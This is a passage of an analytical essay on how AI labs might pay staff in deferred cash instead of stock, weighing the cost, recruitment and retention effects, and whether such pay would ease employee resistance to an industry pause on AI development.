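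Staff also worry about losing what they have. Wealth advisers say their clients at AI labs keep asking what would happen to their money if AI is a bubble, according to The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026). One adviser considered only about 5 percent of his clients panic sellers and said a much larger group planned to sell at certain prices. At another firm, about half the clients wanted less exposure to technology, while the rest hoped to buy more after a crash.

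People who hire wealth advisers may be unusually worried about their portfolios, and we can't tell from share sales how someone behaves at work. But these reports do suggest how staff would react to deferred cash. An employee who already depends on one company for a salary and most of their savings would not welcome deferred pay that also depends on it. The same employee might gladly swap some shares for cash, preferably paid immediately.

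Selling shares would slightly increase the effect of a deferred claim. If an employee with $2 million of deferred cash and $44 million of shares sold 45 percent of the shares, their hurdle would rise from 1.03 percent to 1.05 percent. Their stake in the lab's success would change much more, falling from $44 million of shares to $24 million.

### What deferral would cost in recruitment

A lab that deferred pay would have to compete with very large offers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI told investors it expected its stock-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. Meta offered some senior researchers and executives packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. It hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

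Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was one of those who moved. He became chief scientist at Meta AI and later signed the statement on pacing. Evidently, people can change labs while labs are competing on pay and still favor slowing the whole industry. A lab would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on its staff's public views to keep them through years of deferral.

Employees would also want extra pay for the wait and the risk of default. The junior debt that depends on Anthropic's ability to pay yields about 8.5 percent a year. At that rate, a promise of about $3 million due in five years is worth $2 million today. Employees can't spread the risk across many companies as investors can, so they would probably want more. If they discounted future pay at 18 percent a year, as in PwC's British survey, they would want $4.6 million.

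If Anthropic could borrow at 8.5 percent, promising each employee $4.6 million in deferred pay would cost it about $1 million more in today's money than paying $2 million now. For 800 people, near the legal limit for a plan at a company of its size, the extra cost would be roughly $830 million. Anthropic could afford that, which is about a third of 1 percent of its cash. It is less clear why it should spend the money, because the plan would do little to change the hurdle of anyone who already owns a lot of stock.

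A voluntary plan might also attract the employees it would influence least. Suppose one employee thinks the lab has a 2 percent chance of failing within five years and another thinks it has a 30 percent chance. If employees would recover 37 percent of what they were owed after a failure, and we ignore any discount for the wait, the first values a $2 million promise at about $1.97 million and the second at $1.62 million. The optimist is more likely to join, although the promise would do more to make the pessimist careful. If the lab made the plan compulsory, the pessimist would have an extra reason to leave.

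That could be a serious loss for safety, because an employee who expects disaster at the lab may be right about the danger of its models even if they are wrong about its finances. Some cautious people might prefer the plan, however, because fixed pay varies less than stock. Deferral is more likely to drive out cautious employees if they worry more about the lab's survival than about a falling share price, but nobody has asked them which worries them more.

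### Retention and support for a pause

Fixed pay has a clear advantage in retaining employees because it holds its value when the share price falls. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that the chip company Cerebras lost much of its market value in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had kept their shares. If a new hire at an AI lab would forfeit $2 million of unvested stock by leaving, and the share price halves, only $1 million is left to keep them. If a quarter of the award were deferred cash instead, $1.25 million would be left.

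Deferred pay works only if employees forfeit it when they resign, which would make it harder for someone like Coxon to leave in protest. A lab could let people keep the award if they resign over a documented safety concern, but it would need someone independent to judge which concerns were genuine. The amounts would also have to be very large to matter to the people Meta tried to recruit, or to early employees who could already afford to retire.

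Keeping staff matters most during a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a lab's leaders may never pause if they expect their best researchers to revolt or join rivals. Those researchers tend to have high status and long-standing connections within the lab. If they left, they would take their knowledge to companies still racing, so the pause could speed up those competitors. One reader suggested paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value if the lab stops advancing its models, and another that labs buy back employees' shares.

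Deferred cash would somewhat reduce the financial part of this problem. If a pause lowered the share price by 20 percent, the recent hire with $1.5 million of shares would lose $300,000. Replacing a third of those shares with deferred cash would cut the loss to $200,000, provided the pause was too short to threaten the lab's solvency. Ordinary cash would cut the loss by the same amount and stay safe even in a long pause. Adding $2 million of deferred cash to the average Anthropic employee's package, without replacing any shares, would leave their $8.8 million loss on shares unchanged.

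A full buyback is no longer realistic at Anthropic. Buying out every employee option and stock unit at the offer price would cost about $227 billion, or about 90 percent of the company's cash. The post's other suggestions are cheaper: warning staff early if a pause looks likely, planning other projects for them and offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. Paying all 5,300 employees for three months at $400,000 a year each would cost $530 million. This would protect their salaries but cover only about 1 percent of their losses if the share price fell by 20 percent.

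A lab could instead promise in advance to cover part of that loss for the people rivals would most want to hire. For 200 researchers with $44 million of shares each, covering a 20 percent fall in full would cost about $1.8 billion. Those researchers would then have no financial reason to oppose a short pause. The lab would still have to give them a reason to stay after it had paid them, and rivals would keep training new researchers in the meantime.
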